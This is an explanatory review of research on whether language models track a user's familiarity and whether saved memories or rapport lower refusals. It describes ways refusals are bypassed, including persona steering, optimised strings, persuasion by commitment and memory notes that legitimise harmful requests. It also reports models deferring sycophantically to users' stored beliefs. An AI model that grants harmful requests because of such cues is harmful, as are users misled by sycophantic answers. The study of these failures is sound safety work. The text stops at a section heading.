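# Do language models track how familiar a user is, and does it change what they refuse?

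## The question and the tools for answering it

Developers train chat assistants built on large language models to refuse some requests, mainly those where an answer could help someone cause harm. Since 2024, researchers have learned a fair amount about how refusals arise inside the model. Other researchers have found that models infer things about the user, and that some of those inferences appear in the model's internal activity. Together, these findings raise the question of whether a model also tracks its relationship with the user, and whether that changes what it refuses.

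Suppose two people send a language model the same borderline request, asking how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key. One sends it as the first message of a new conversation. The other sends it after five months of friendly exchanges about the small office she manages. If the model refuses the first person and helps the second, what differed inside the model?

The history reaches the model only as text, either as old messages still in its context window (the text it processes at once) or as notes that a memory feature has saved and put back. The two inputs therefore differ in many ways besides friendliness. The office manager's history is much longer, contains facts that make an innocent purpose likely, includes many earlier requests that the assistant granted, and may have made the assistant chattier. Only part of this is a relationship. A rapport effect is a change in the model's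 behaviour caused by a friendly or long-standing relationship, with the request held fixed. If the model helps because it has read that she runs an office, that is not clearly a rapport effect.

Familiarity, the state of the relationship between user and assistant, has three parts, and each can be present without the others. Tenure is how long the relationship has lasted, in turns, sessions or stated time. Warmth is how friendly and affectionate the exchange is, on either side. Trust is the assistant's willingness to act on user claims it cannot check. A customer who has quarrelled with a support bot every week for a year has tenure without warmth, while a first message can be affectionate before there is any tenure. If a hospital tells the model through its software that all users are nurses, the model may trust a nurse's claims at the first turn, without tenure or warmth. Trust also differs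 from perceived trustworthiness, which is the model's estimate of the user's competence, good intent and integrity. A model could rate a user as honest but still not act on their claims because of its instructions.

The question also bundles together claims that need different evidence:

- Readability: the model's activations carry information about the relationship, so someone with access to them could tell the office manager's conversation from the stranger's.
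- Use: later computation depends on that information, so that altering it alters what the model does.
- Mediation: real rapport, built up in ordinary conversation, changes refusals, and does so by way of this internal representation.

Readability is easy to satisfy, because a model that can continue a conversation sensibly has to keep some information about how the conversation has gone. It would be surprising if none of that information correlated with how long the user has been around or how warm the exchange has been. Mediation is the claim that matters for safety, and it can be false even when readability and use both hold. It can also be false when refusals fall after a long friendly history, if the length of the text alone caused the drop.

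### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token at each of its layers. These numbers are its activations. In the Qwen2.5 family of open models the list runs from 1,536 numbers in a small version to 5,120 in a larger one, according to Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Each layer adds to the vector it receives. First an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward step (the MLP) works on each token separately:

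$$\tilde{x} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\mathrm{next}} = \tilde{x} + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x})$$

The residual stream is a running total that every layer reads from and adds to, so a much later layer can read a signal that an early layer added.

A direction is a vector in this space along which some property varies. Researchers usually find one with difference-in-means, which takes the average activation over examples that have the property and subtracts the average over examples that lack it. In a toy model with only two numbers per token, two conversations with familiar users might give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 5), and two with strangers might give (1, 1) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), so the familiarity direction is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives a vector of length one, (0.6, 0.8).

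| Conversation | Activation | Score along the direction | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar user A | (4, 5) | 6.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| Familiar user B | (6, 5) | 7.6 | (1.44, −1.08) |
| Stranger A | (1, 1) | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| Stranger B | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (1.44, −1.08) |

The score is a weighted sum, which for familiar user A is 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4. A linear probe is a classifier that computes such a sum and compares it with a threshold. Here, a threshold of 4.5 sorts all four conversations correctly. Researchers usually fit the probe's weights to labelled examples, so the weights may not match the difference-in-means direction.

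Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Adding (3, 4) to stranger A's activation gives (4, 5), the same activation as familiar user A, so the toy model treats the stranger as familiar from that point on. Ablation removes the component along the direction, so an activation $x$ becomes $x - (x \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$, where $\hat{d}$ is the direction scaled to length one. The last column of the table shows that the familiar pair then lands on the same two points as the strangers, so a probe can no longer tell them apart, though real activations never separate this neatly.

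Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose the toy model refuses whenever an activation scores high along a refusal direction. If that direction is (0.8, −0.6), its cosine similarity with the familiarity direction is 0, and steering stranger A towards familiarity leaves the refusal score at 0.2. If it is (−1, 0), the cosine similarity is −0.6, and the same steering lowers the refusal score by 3.

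Two unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually nearly at right angles, so a researcher has to compare a measured cosine with what chance would give. The chance level varies even within a single model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) puts the chance cosine at 0.012 for unrelated directions spread evenly through the space of OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. At the token just before the reply, the model's activity occupies only about fifteen effective dimensions, and the cosine between unrelated directions exceeds 0.41 about one time in twenty. A cosine of 0.3, which would be striking if directions were spread evenly, would therefore be unremarkable at that token.

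### How a model comes to refuse

The current account of refusal starts with Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction in the model's activations that controlled refusal. Removing it disabled refusal, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. They computed this direction, now called the refusal direction, by difference-in-means, subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones.

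Identifying a direction that controls refusal explains little about how the model comes to refuse. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, sketched a sequence of stages. Early and middle layers determine whether the request should be refused. Middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and attention spreads it across the tokens. Later layers read this signal and produce an apology if it is strong.

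Their own experiments examined the early stage of refusal in a small Gemma 2 model. They took harmless prompts near the border of refusal, such as a request for a strategy for hugging a person, and computed which early features would most raise the refusal signal. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many mostly inactive components, each ideally matching one concept. For the hugging prompt, the top feature concerned sexual content, and switching it on made the model refuse and say it could not generate sexually explicit material. The features that most lowered the refusal signal concerned social gestures, farewells and greetings. These fit a prompt about hugging and may only reflect an innocent reading of the request, so they are weak evidence that warmth lowers refusal. The experiments mainly illustrate the idea, since they used only three hand-written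 prompts and one arbitrarily chosen layer.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, showed that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. They compared the model's internal representations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. Harmful requests that the model mistakenly answered sat close to other harmful requests at the first token, but close to accepted harmless requests at the second. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction taken from the first token and the refusal direction taken from the second had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Contrasting harmful and harmless prompts can therefore yield a direction for harm or a direction for refusal, depending on which token a researcher uses.

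Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish them. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". A reader objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing it, which counts against saying that the refusal direction mediates refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name describes a function, and that the direction may do something as shallow as eliciting refusal words. The objection doesn't change the finding that the two directions have different effects, but it does limit what one can infer from the name "refusal direction".

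Several 2026 papers find the same gap between detecting harm and refusing in different models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages, to explain why such models often refuse a request in English but grant it in a less well-resourced language. The harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine of about 0.9 in the middle layers, so a failure to detect harm did not explain the difference. The change that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, and grew towards the end of the network. When Kompella and Mahajan injected the harm direction during a single pass, its effect faded within about two layers. Re-applying it at every generated token restored refusal in 65 per cent of the harmful cases that the model had been answering, against about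 13 per cent for a random direction of the same size. In this model, then, the refusal takes shape as the model writes. Kompella and Mahajan did not test whether this holds for models that reply without a reasoning trace.

A starker example of the separation between detecting harm and refusing comes from recurrent-depth models, which run the same layers several times. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that one such model, cut to a single loop, kept 96 per cent of its harm detection but only 16 per cent of its refusal gap, the study's measure of refusing behaviour. Developers have started to treat this separation as a weakness to repair. *HARC* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together.

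The 2024 result's claim of a single refusal direction has not held up well either. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for directions that steadily increase refusal when added, and that stop refusal when removed without disrupting replies to harmless requests. In every model they tested, they found cones of such directions, spanning up to five dimensions. They also found that a direction perpendicular to the standard one was not independent of it, because ablating either weakened the other in later layers. The toy example is misleading here because a real model has further, non-linear layers in which perpendicular signals can interact. Several refusal directions did pass their stricter test, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction leave the other's presence unchanged at every layer.

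In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven sets of prompts, covering dangerous requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, incomplete questions and harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. The cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along any of them had nearly the same effect. The models refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and mostly the style of the refusal varied. Ablating the directions revealed clearer differences, as models without the safety direction still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of the prompts that were unanswerable for reasons other than safety.

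Studies of refusal also have to choose which tokens and layers to examine. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found the strongest causal effect at the tokens immediately after the harmful words, in the middle of the sequence, although most studies measure at the end. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that ablating refusal features in a late layer of Gemma 2 changed the wording from "I cannot" to impersonal warnings about the danger. Late layers seem to control how a refusal is worded as well as whether one appears.

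Steering a model's persona can also block refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards a compliant assistant persona (the character the model itself takes on), and its refusal rate fell from 97 to 2 per cent. Restoring the refusal signal in late layers partly brought refusals back, but restoring it in early layers did not. They conclude that the model still computed the refusal but failed to express it. The drop in refusals overstates how often the model complied, because 56 per cent of the steered outputs were degenerate, a category that includes incoherent text.

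Five months of friendly conversation could therefore affect the answer to the filing cabinet request in several ways. They might change how the model classifies the request, so that it no longer treats opening a cabinet as suspect. They might reduce the model's activation along the refusal direction without changing the classification. Or they might shift the assistant persona, which then keeps a fully formed refusal out of the output. The user would see the same helpful answer in each case, but in the last two the model would still class the request as potentially harmful if asked.

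### What a probe or a steering result can establish

A probe can succeed by reading information that has no effect on the behaviour in question, as in the toy model with perpendicular directions, where the probe is perfect but refusal does not depend on what it reads. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar result in OLMo-3, where a probe read moral content with 100 per cent accuracy at all 25 training stages examined. To test what refusal depended on, the study swapped successively larger parts of the moral representation between matched pairs of requests and measured how far the model's responses changed to match. Moral judgement changed more as the swapped part grew, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction could produce. About three-quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral representation. This causal result comes from 42 pairs in one model,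 and a lighter check on Llama 3.1 8B suggested that refusal in that model does depend on broad moral content. I expect results for familiarity to vary between model families too, so a finding in one would be a poor guide to another.

The choice of direction matters too. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained a detector whose direction identified harm well but did not control refusal when amplified, whereas a difference-in-means direction did. To check that their probe was not picking up surface cues, they used harmful and harmless prompts matched for wording and length. A classifier using surface features scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the probe on activations scored 0.99. Studies of tenure need the same control because a conversation is longer at its fortieth turn than at its first, so a probe that only registered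 position in the text would seem to detect familiarity.

Steering shows that changing a model's activations can change its behaviour, but not that the model takes that route in ordinary conversation. Adding a vector tests whether a signal is sufficient for a behaviour and ablation tests whether it is necessary, but a signal can be one without being the other. In *Refusal mechanisms*, an early set of experiments on Llama 2, Arditi identified attention heads that were sufficient to induce refusal. Ablating those heads did not stop the model from strongly refusing harmful prompts, so other pathways must have been available. *How Models Say No* describes the reverse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. Removing certain harm-detecting features abolished refusal, but injecting them into harmless prompts had no effect.

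Steering can also push activations to places that no conversation would reach. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore tested whether any input text could act on one of their independent refusal directions. An automated search found strings that did, and these got past the model's refusals 36 per cent of the time. Because the strings were optimised for this purpose, the result does not show that everyday prompts act on the direction. Joad and colleagues state that their interventions test whether a direction is relevant and do not establish causal mediation.

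The finding that many different vectors can have the same effect on behavior complicates research on rapport. Suppose a researcher subtracts the activations of cold conversations from those of friendly ones, steers the model along the resulting vector, and sees fewer refusals. Friendly transcripts probably contain more granted requests, so the vector may encode a good deal of compliance, and comparing it with a random direction would not reveal this. The researcher would still need to show that real friendly conversations move the activations along this direction by a comparable amount, and that blocking the movement brings the refusals back. The first step is to test whether refusals change with a user's history at all, which anyone can do without access to activations.

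## Behavioural tests of whether a user's history changes refusals

Assistants with harmless notes about a user answer more harmful requests than assistants with no notes. It is much less clear whether rapport causes any of this increase. The tests that found the increase changed the user's apparent circumstances, the topics in the text and the friendliness of the history all at once, and tests that changed less found smaller or even opposite effects.

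### Harmful requests from users with a saved history

In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark, PS-Bench, to compare assistants that remember their user with assistants that do not. They took ten fictional users with long chat histories about routines, hobbies, work and plans, and loaded each history into five memory systems, which save notes from old conversations and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a new message. Each assistant then received 750 harmful requests, mostly from existing safety benchmarks, along with the three notes its memory system had retrieved. The memoryless assistant got the same requests and instructions without the notes. An automatic classifier counted a reply as harmful if the reply accepted the request's premise and gave usable detail. The classifier agreed with human annotators on 96 per cent of a sample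 of 160 replies.

Harmful responses rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system:

| Model | Harmful responses without memory | With memory (range over five systems) | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 10.0–14.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 3.7–6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 8.1–13.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 5.3–13.6 |
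| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 12.4–21.9 |

Guo and colleagues report these as relative increases of 15.8 to 243.7 per cent. The top figure exaggerates the change because DeepSeek-V3.2 started from only 9 per cent, but a rise of 22 percentage points is still large. All five models are older than today's leading ones, so the size of the effect may have changed.

The pattern did not hold for every kind of request. In GPT-4o-mini, four of the five memory systems slightly lowered the rate of harmful responses to requests about abuse, which was already 52 per cent without memory. Results for requests for private information were mixed, partly because an assistant can only leak an address that is in its notes. When Guo and colleagues planted made-up personal details in the histories, the leak rate for GPT-4o with the A-Mem memory system rose from 7.4 to 26.8 per cent.

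The size of the rise also depended on the memory system. Mem0, which stores short, abstract notes, produced the smallest rise in four of the five models. Guo and colleagues conclude that detailed memories are more harmful, but A-Mem, which keeps detailed episodes, produced the smallest rise in GPT-4o. The systems also differ in how relevant their notes are. When one user sent a message about self-harm, MemU retrieved notes about how nature made her feel centred, while Mem0 retrieved fragments with almost no content, such as a record that she would look at a tip. A system may therefore look safer simply because it retrieves fewer relevant notes.

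### Why the notes might matter

Guo and colleagues call the failure intent legitimation. The model infers an innocent purpose from harmless facts about the user, and so treats a request it would otherwise refuse as justified. This does not require a relationship between the model and the user.

In their main test of this explanation, Guo and colleagues added chat sessions on a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness, to some users' histories. Harmful responses rose mainly in the request categories that matched the theme, and stayed level or fell elsewhere. The researchers infer that the match between memory and request drives the effect, not the amount of memory. The result supports the claim about matching but can't rule out an effect of amount, because the assistant read only three notes per request however long the stored history was.

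When they did vary the number of notes, in GPT-4o-mini, harmful responses rose from 25.1 per cent with one note to 31.2 per cent with ten under a system called LDAgent, and from 26.4 to 31.9 per cent under another called MemOS. Three things changed together in this comparison, because ten notes make the prompt longer, are more likely to include something that fits the request, and suggest a longer acquaintance.

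Adding a written profile of the user's character raised the rate by a further 5.6 points with LDAgent and 6.7 with MemOS, roughly twice the effect of going from three notes to ten. A profile describes a person but contains little about how long or how warmly that person has talked with the assistant, so the increase seems to come more from inferences about the user than from inferences about the relationship. However, Guo and colleagues suggest that a profile may also make the model more empathetic or compliant.

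Guo and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's activations on a set of harmful and harmless prompts. The axis along which the activations varied most also separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Adding notes to harmful requests moved their activations from near the harmful end of this axis towards the harmless end, as intent legitimation predicts. But the notes are themselves harmless text, and adding any harmless text might have the same effect. The evidence linking the shift to refusals is also only correlational, because they did not move the activations back to see whether refusals returned.

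Finally, Guo and colleagues tested a remedy. Before answering, the assistant looked for notes that might legitimise the request, then wrote itself a short reminder not to let them excuse anything unsafe. In GPT-4o-mini, this cut harmful responses from 28.7 to 19.6 per cent with MemOS and from 28.5 to 19.4 per cent with MemU. They take the improvement as a sign that intent legitimation is the main cause. However, both reduced rates are below the 23.1 per cent for the assistant with no memory, so the reminder did more than cancel the effect of the notes. A reminder to put safety first would probably reduce harmful responses whatever had caused them.

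### Signs of a relationship in PS-Bench

Some of the notes in PS-Bench do describe a relationship between the user and the assistant. Guo and colleagues adapted the histories from a dataset of long-running dialogues between two people and recast one speaker as the assistant, so the assistant often appears in the notes as a friend. One note records that the user wanted to plan a hiking trip with the assistant and their dogs, and others record the two encouraging each other. These notes describe a warmer and more mutual acquaintance than most real users have with a chatbot, which could inflate any rapport effect.

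Guo and colleagues suggest that established trust could make an assistant too compliant. The instructions for spotting risky notes list five ways a note could legitimise a request, one of which is intimacy, shared secrets or emotional dependence. But they give no separate results for notes of this kind, so the suggestion remains untested.

The closest thing to a test is Guo and colleagues' comparison of ten users. A language model wrote 1,986 harmful requests, each fitted to one user's life. They single out Deborah, who had lost people close to her and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support. With Qwen3-235B, the rate of harmful responses to her requests rose from 15.8 per cent without memory to an average of 37.1 per cent across three memory systems. For Evan, whose chats were about daily routines, it rose from 6.6 to 13.9 per cent. Guo and colleagues conclude that agents serving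 emotionally dependent users are more at risk.

This is weak evidence for an effect of warmth. Deborah and Evan differed in the requests they sent as well as in their histories, and Deborah's requests drew more harmful responses even without memory. The ranking also changes with the model. In GPT-4o-mini, Deborah's rate rose by 7 points, while another user, Joanna, had a rise of 12. With only ten users, one bereaved person's results could reflect many things besides dependence on the assistant.

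### Whether any history would do

PS-Bench never gives the assistant another user's notes, so it is hard to tell whether refusals fall because of what the notes contain or because the assistant has a history with the user at all. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this control, but for sycophancy, which here means deferring to a user's stored beliefs or self-image when the question calls for an objective answer.

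Across 18 models, the median failure rate on Pulipaka and colleagues' 200 sycophancy cases was about 97 per cent. The rate is this high partly because an automated search selected combinations of memories and questions that reliably produced failures, and because a model failed a case if any of its three replies was sycophantic. GPT-5.2, the best performer, failed 59 per cent of cases under this rule and 36 per cent when judged on a single reply. These figures show how badly memory can distort an answer, but they are a poor guide to how often it does so in everyday use.

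With memory switched off, the average failure rate across five models fell to about 30 per cent. In a separate check on 50 cases, Pulipaka and colleagues replaced each user's memories with those of a randomly chosen other user, and failure rates fell from between 59 and 100 per cent to between 6 and 42 per cent. The assistant still had a set of personal notes about its user, so most of the effect must have come from what the notes contained. If refusals work the same way, they would depend much more on whether a user's history is relevant than on whether the user has one.

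Sycophancy and refusal may not depend on a user's history in the same way. A sycophantic answer needs a belief to agree with, so random memories remove what the test measures. A friendly history could loosen refusals even if nothing in it is relevant to the request. The sycophancy failures are still relevant to trust, because in some cases the notes recorded a user's claim to expertise, and models deferred to it 92 per cent of the time on average. A model that defers to a claim it cannot check on a factual question might also do so when the claim is a reason to grant a risky request.

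Pulipaka and colleagues also placed some of their questions at the end of conversations with three to five user turns, where the earlier turns either led up to the question or were unrelated to it. Models failed the final question about as often as when it was asked alone. This suggests that a few turns of conversation add little to the effect of the memories, but several models were already failing nearly every sycophancy case, so their failure rates could hardly rise.

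### What one earlier exchange does

Saved notes compress a history into a few lines. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of real earlier turns. In the technique of the title, a person makes a large request, gets a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. The study used 60 small requests, each asking for one negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received every request under four conditions, ten times each:

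- Cold: the small request is the whole conversation.
- Larger request first: the model receives an exaggerated version, normally refuses it, and then receives the small request.
- Answered warm-up: the model first answers a neutral factual question on the same topic.
- Unrelated refusal: the model first refuses an exaggerated request on another topic.

Two models from other companies judged each reply, and Jordan counted a request as granted only if both agreed. Results for four of the nine models show how much the effects varied:

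| Condition | Opus 5 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 29.3% | 29.8% | 58.8% | 24.7% |
| Answered warm-up | 10.8% | 0.3% | 41.0% | 0.7% |
| Larger request first | 65.8% | 13.8% | 43.3% | 1.7% |
| Unrelated refusal | 44.0% | 0.3% | 35.3% | 0.3% |

The last row comes from a second run, in which the cold rates were within about two points of those shown.

The warm-up is the condition most relevant to rapport. It lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 points on average, so a user who had just had a successful exchange with the assistant was less likely to get the next request granted than a stranger was. This is evidence against the idea that any pleasant prior contact makes a model more lenient. The warm-up doesn't test the effect of warmth or an established relationship, because it was a single exchange, and a question about what services advertising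 agencies offer is civil but not friendly.

The drop also does not apply to refusals in general. Jordan tested six of the models on public benchmark requests that they refused only some of the time, and the warm-up had no effect or a slightly positive one. The two sets of requests call for different kinds of refusal. When models declined to name the most complacent agency, they nearly always explained that they had no good basis for a judgement, whereas the benchmark requests mostly asked for usable material such as instructions or code. A factual opening question may simply make a model more likely to stick to facts, and so less likely to give an unsupported opinion. Jordan did not test that explanation, and the study did not include a harmless opening question on an unrelated topic.

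The two refusal conditions show that the assistant's own earlier behaviour can matter more than the user's. After refusing an unrelated request, Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 became more willing to grant the small request, two other Anthropic models barely changed, and the remaining five became less willing. All nine models were more willing to grant the small request after refusing a larger version of it than after refusing an unrelated request, though the difference ranged from under 1 point to 23. A long history with a real user will contain both refusals and granted requests, and these could make the next refusal more or less likely, depending on the model.

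Having granted earlier requests can make a model much more likely to comply with later ones. Jordan cites Meincke and colleagues (2026), who tried seven human persuasion techniques on language models over 126,000 conversations. On average, the techniques raised compliance with objectionable requests from 35 to 51 per cent. The strongest was commitment, which relies on the model having already complied with something. On GPT-5 mini, it doubled the share of requests that the model did not refuse, from 33 to 66 per cent, while Jordan's neutral warm-up cut the same model's compliance from 46 to 12 per cent. The two studies used different requests, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, what the assistant has already agreed to seems to matter more than whether it has already been helpful. If a friendly history includes many borderline requests that the model granted, those alone could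 lower refusals.

Jordan's results also affect which baseline an experiment should use. Suppose a neutral exchange lowers compliance by 18 points and warmth raises it by 18. Comparing a friendly conversation with a request with no prior conversation would then show no effect, while comparing it with a neutral conversation would show an 18-point effect. Both results would be correct, but only the second comparison would isolate warmth.

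### Rapport that researchers built on purpose

In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) deliberately created friendly relationships between two copies of the same model. One copy tried to win the trust of the other. The second copy received the first copy's messages as user messages, so the setup resembles a user getting to know an assistant. Buyl and colleagues built rapport by having the two copies make small talk for three turns, by inserting one of six prewritten friendly dialogues, or by telling the second copy in its instructions that the two had a relationship, such as a long collaboration. Some runs combined the instructions with small talk.

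They then measured trust in three ways. Using a questionnaire that psychologists use for close relationships, they asked the model directly how dependable and predictable its partner was, and how much faith it had in that partner. In investment games, the model chose how much of a sum, up to $100,000, to hand over in the hope of a return. In a persuasion test, they presented arguments against the model's usual answer to a contentious question and recorded whether the answer changed. They used the same arguments, word for word, with and without rapport.

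GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 were easier to persuade after another copy of the same model built rapport with them through small talk unrelated to the questions. This is the most direct behavioural evidence that a friendly or long-standing relationship can change what a model does. Instructing the first copy to be empathetic or humorous worked about as well as giving it no instructions on how to build rapport. Telling the second copy only that it was talking to another AI had much less effect than describing a relationship.

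The other two measures gave different results. DeepSeek-V3's questionnaire answers hardly changed, yet small talk made it especially easy to persuade, and it invested less after rapport when the stakes were high. Ways of building rapport that scored well on one persuasion task tended to score well on the others, and the same was true across parts of the questionnaire. Correlations between the persuasion tasks and the questionnaire were weak or strongly negative. Asking a model how much it trusts someone is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will act on what that person tells it. In the terms used here, the persuasion test comes closest to measuring trust, while the questionnaire mostly records what the model will say about its partner. Buyl and colleagues suspect that sycophancy inflates those answers.

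None of this shows that rapport affects refusals, because a model can change its answer about whether the moon has an atmosphere without going against its safety training. The experiment also had no condition with three turns of neutral or unfriendly talk, so the persuasion effect of small talk could have come from having any conversation. That possibility is worth testing separately, because Jordan's warm-up result shows that a neutral exchange can change a model's next answer.

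### How large an effect to expect

Differences between models can be much larger than the effect of who is asking. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often 16 open models refused harmless classification tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is. Each prompt mentioned one of 15 personas that varied by race, gender, religion or disability. On the offensiveness task, models' average refusal rates ranged from 0 to 87 per cent. The differences between personas were smaller, with refusal rates averaged over models and the two more sensitive tasks ranging from 4 per cent for an able-bodied person to 15 per cent for a Black person. In a statistical analysis, the choice of model had the strongest influence on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt.

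That ranking needs some care because two old Llama 2 models produced the most extreme rates, and 11 of the 16 models refused fewer than 7 per cent of the offensiveness prompts. The prompts also asked how a certain kind of person would label the text, so they did not present the persona as the user, and they contained no history. The study roughly indicates how much refusals change with a passing mention of identity, which is a much weaker signal than months of conversation.

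PS-Bench suggests that a user's history can matter about as much as the choice of model. Without memory, the five models it tested gave harmful responses 8.6 to 23.1 per cent of the time, a spread of 14.5 points. Adding memory raised the rate by 3.7 to 21.9 points. The size of this effect still depends on the model, and in Jordan's study the model also determined whether an earlier refusal helped or hurt.

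Conversation length is the other obvious influence on refusals. Salmani and Lewis (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that three open models gave safe responses less often the longer an adversarial user persisted. But length, accumulated pressure and any drift in the assistant's persona all grew together, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

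### What changed along with the relationship

The studies differ most in what else changed when the history did:

| Comparison | What varied together | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues: notes or no notes | Tenure, warmth, topic, length and facts about the user | The harmful request |
| Pulipaka and colleagues: a user's own memories or another user's | Topic, stored beliefs and claims of expertise | The question and the presence of memories |
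| Jordan: answered warm-up or cold request | Tenure (by one exchange) and length | The request, its topic and a neutral tone |
| Buyl and colleagues: small talk or none | Tenure, warmth and length | The question and the arguments |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues: persona or no persona | The identity mentioned and, slightly, the wording | The text to classify, with no tenure or warmth |
| Salmani and Lewis: early or late in a conversation | Tenure, length, pressure and the assistant's earlier concessions | The user's harmful aim |

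No study set the assistant's trust directly, so the table includes trust only as stored claims that a model might believe. Buyl and colleagues measured trust as an outcome. The other studies did not record it, though it may have changed.

No study in the table varies warmth while holding tenure, topic and length fixed and then counts refusals. So far, inferences about the user explain the drop in refusals better than a relationship does, because a written profile added much to the drop in PS-Bench, and little of it remained in PersistBench when the memories belonged to someone else. A relationship could still contribute through the same inferences, if a model treats a friendly, regular user as more honest or better-intentioned than a stranger.

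## What probes read about the user

If inferences about the user explain part of the change in refusals, they should be detectable in the model's activations. In 2024 a group at Harvard built TalkTuner, a dashboard that used linear probes to show people what a chatbot had inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. People could also edit those inferences and see the answers change. The probes that read an attribute most accurately were not the best for changing the model's behaviour, and later studies found the same mismatch with other methods.

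The Harvard group added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the end of the conversation and probed the activations there. The sentence makes the attribute easier to read, but it may also lead the model to infer an age it otherwise wouldn't have. A second problem is that language models wrote the training conversations, and as Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), the simulated users mostly revealed their demographics through stereotypes. A probe trained on such data could seem to detect gender when it had only learned to detect stereotypically female hobbies.

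### From the user to the answer

In a later causal mediation analysis, *What Kind of User Are You?*, the same group (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a user's attributes changed the model's internal representation, and how much changing that representation changed the answers. For the first measurement, a probe trained on simulated users identified the self-reported gender of real Reddit commenters with 89.5 per cent accuracy. For the second, they shifted the activations along the probe's direction while models answered 120 requests, which had the same effects as stating the attribute in the prompt. When they gradually raised the user's socioeconomic status in the model's representation, the prices of the items it suggested changed along with it.

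The missing test is to leave the cue in the conversation, block the representation, and check whether the cue's effect disappears. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) did something close to this for film recommendations in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They wrote pairs of five-turn conversations on the same topics, both ending with the same request for five films. Each user turn contained a demographic cue, such as slang or a cultural reference, in one conversation and neutral filler in the other. Subtracting the activations for one conversation from those for the other separates the effect of the cues from the effect of having had a conversation at all.

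Across five models, pairs that differed more in activations tended to differ more in recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Cues suggesting a white user did not significantly change any model's recommendations, and the correlations for those cues were weak. Yan and colleagues then removed the average direction for a cue, in some runs subtracting more than exact removal required. The cleanest result was in Mistral 7B, where doing this for gender cut the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 percentage points and hardly changed the share of race-stereotyped ones. The targeted content fell significantly in only 7 of 18 settings, and in Qwen3-8B race- and age-stereotyped films fell together.

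A result from Yan and colleagues suggests that a single familiarity direction may be hard to find. When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, such as race and gender, they could reconstruct most of the change in the model's activations from the changes each cue produced alone in the same scenario. The average fit was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, but it fell to about 0.1 when they used single-cue changes from a different scenario. Most of a cue's effect on the activations therefore seems to depend on the particular conversation, and an average over many conversations keeps only the small part they share.

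### Why reading well and steering well come apart

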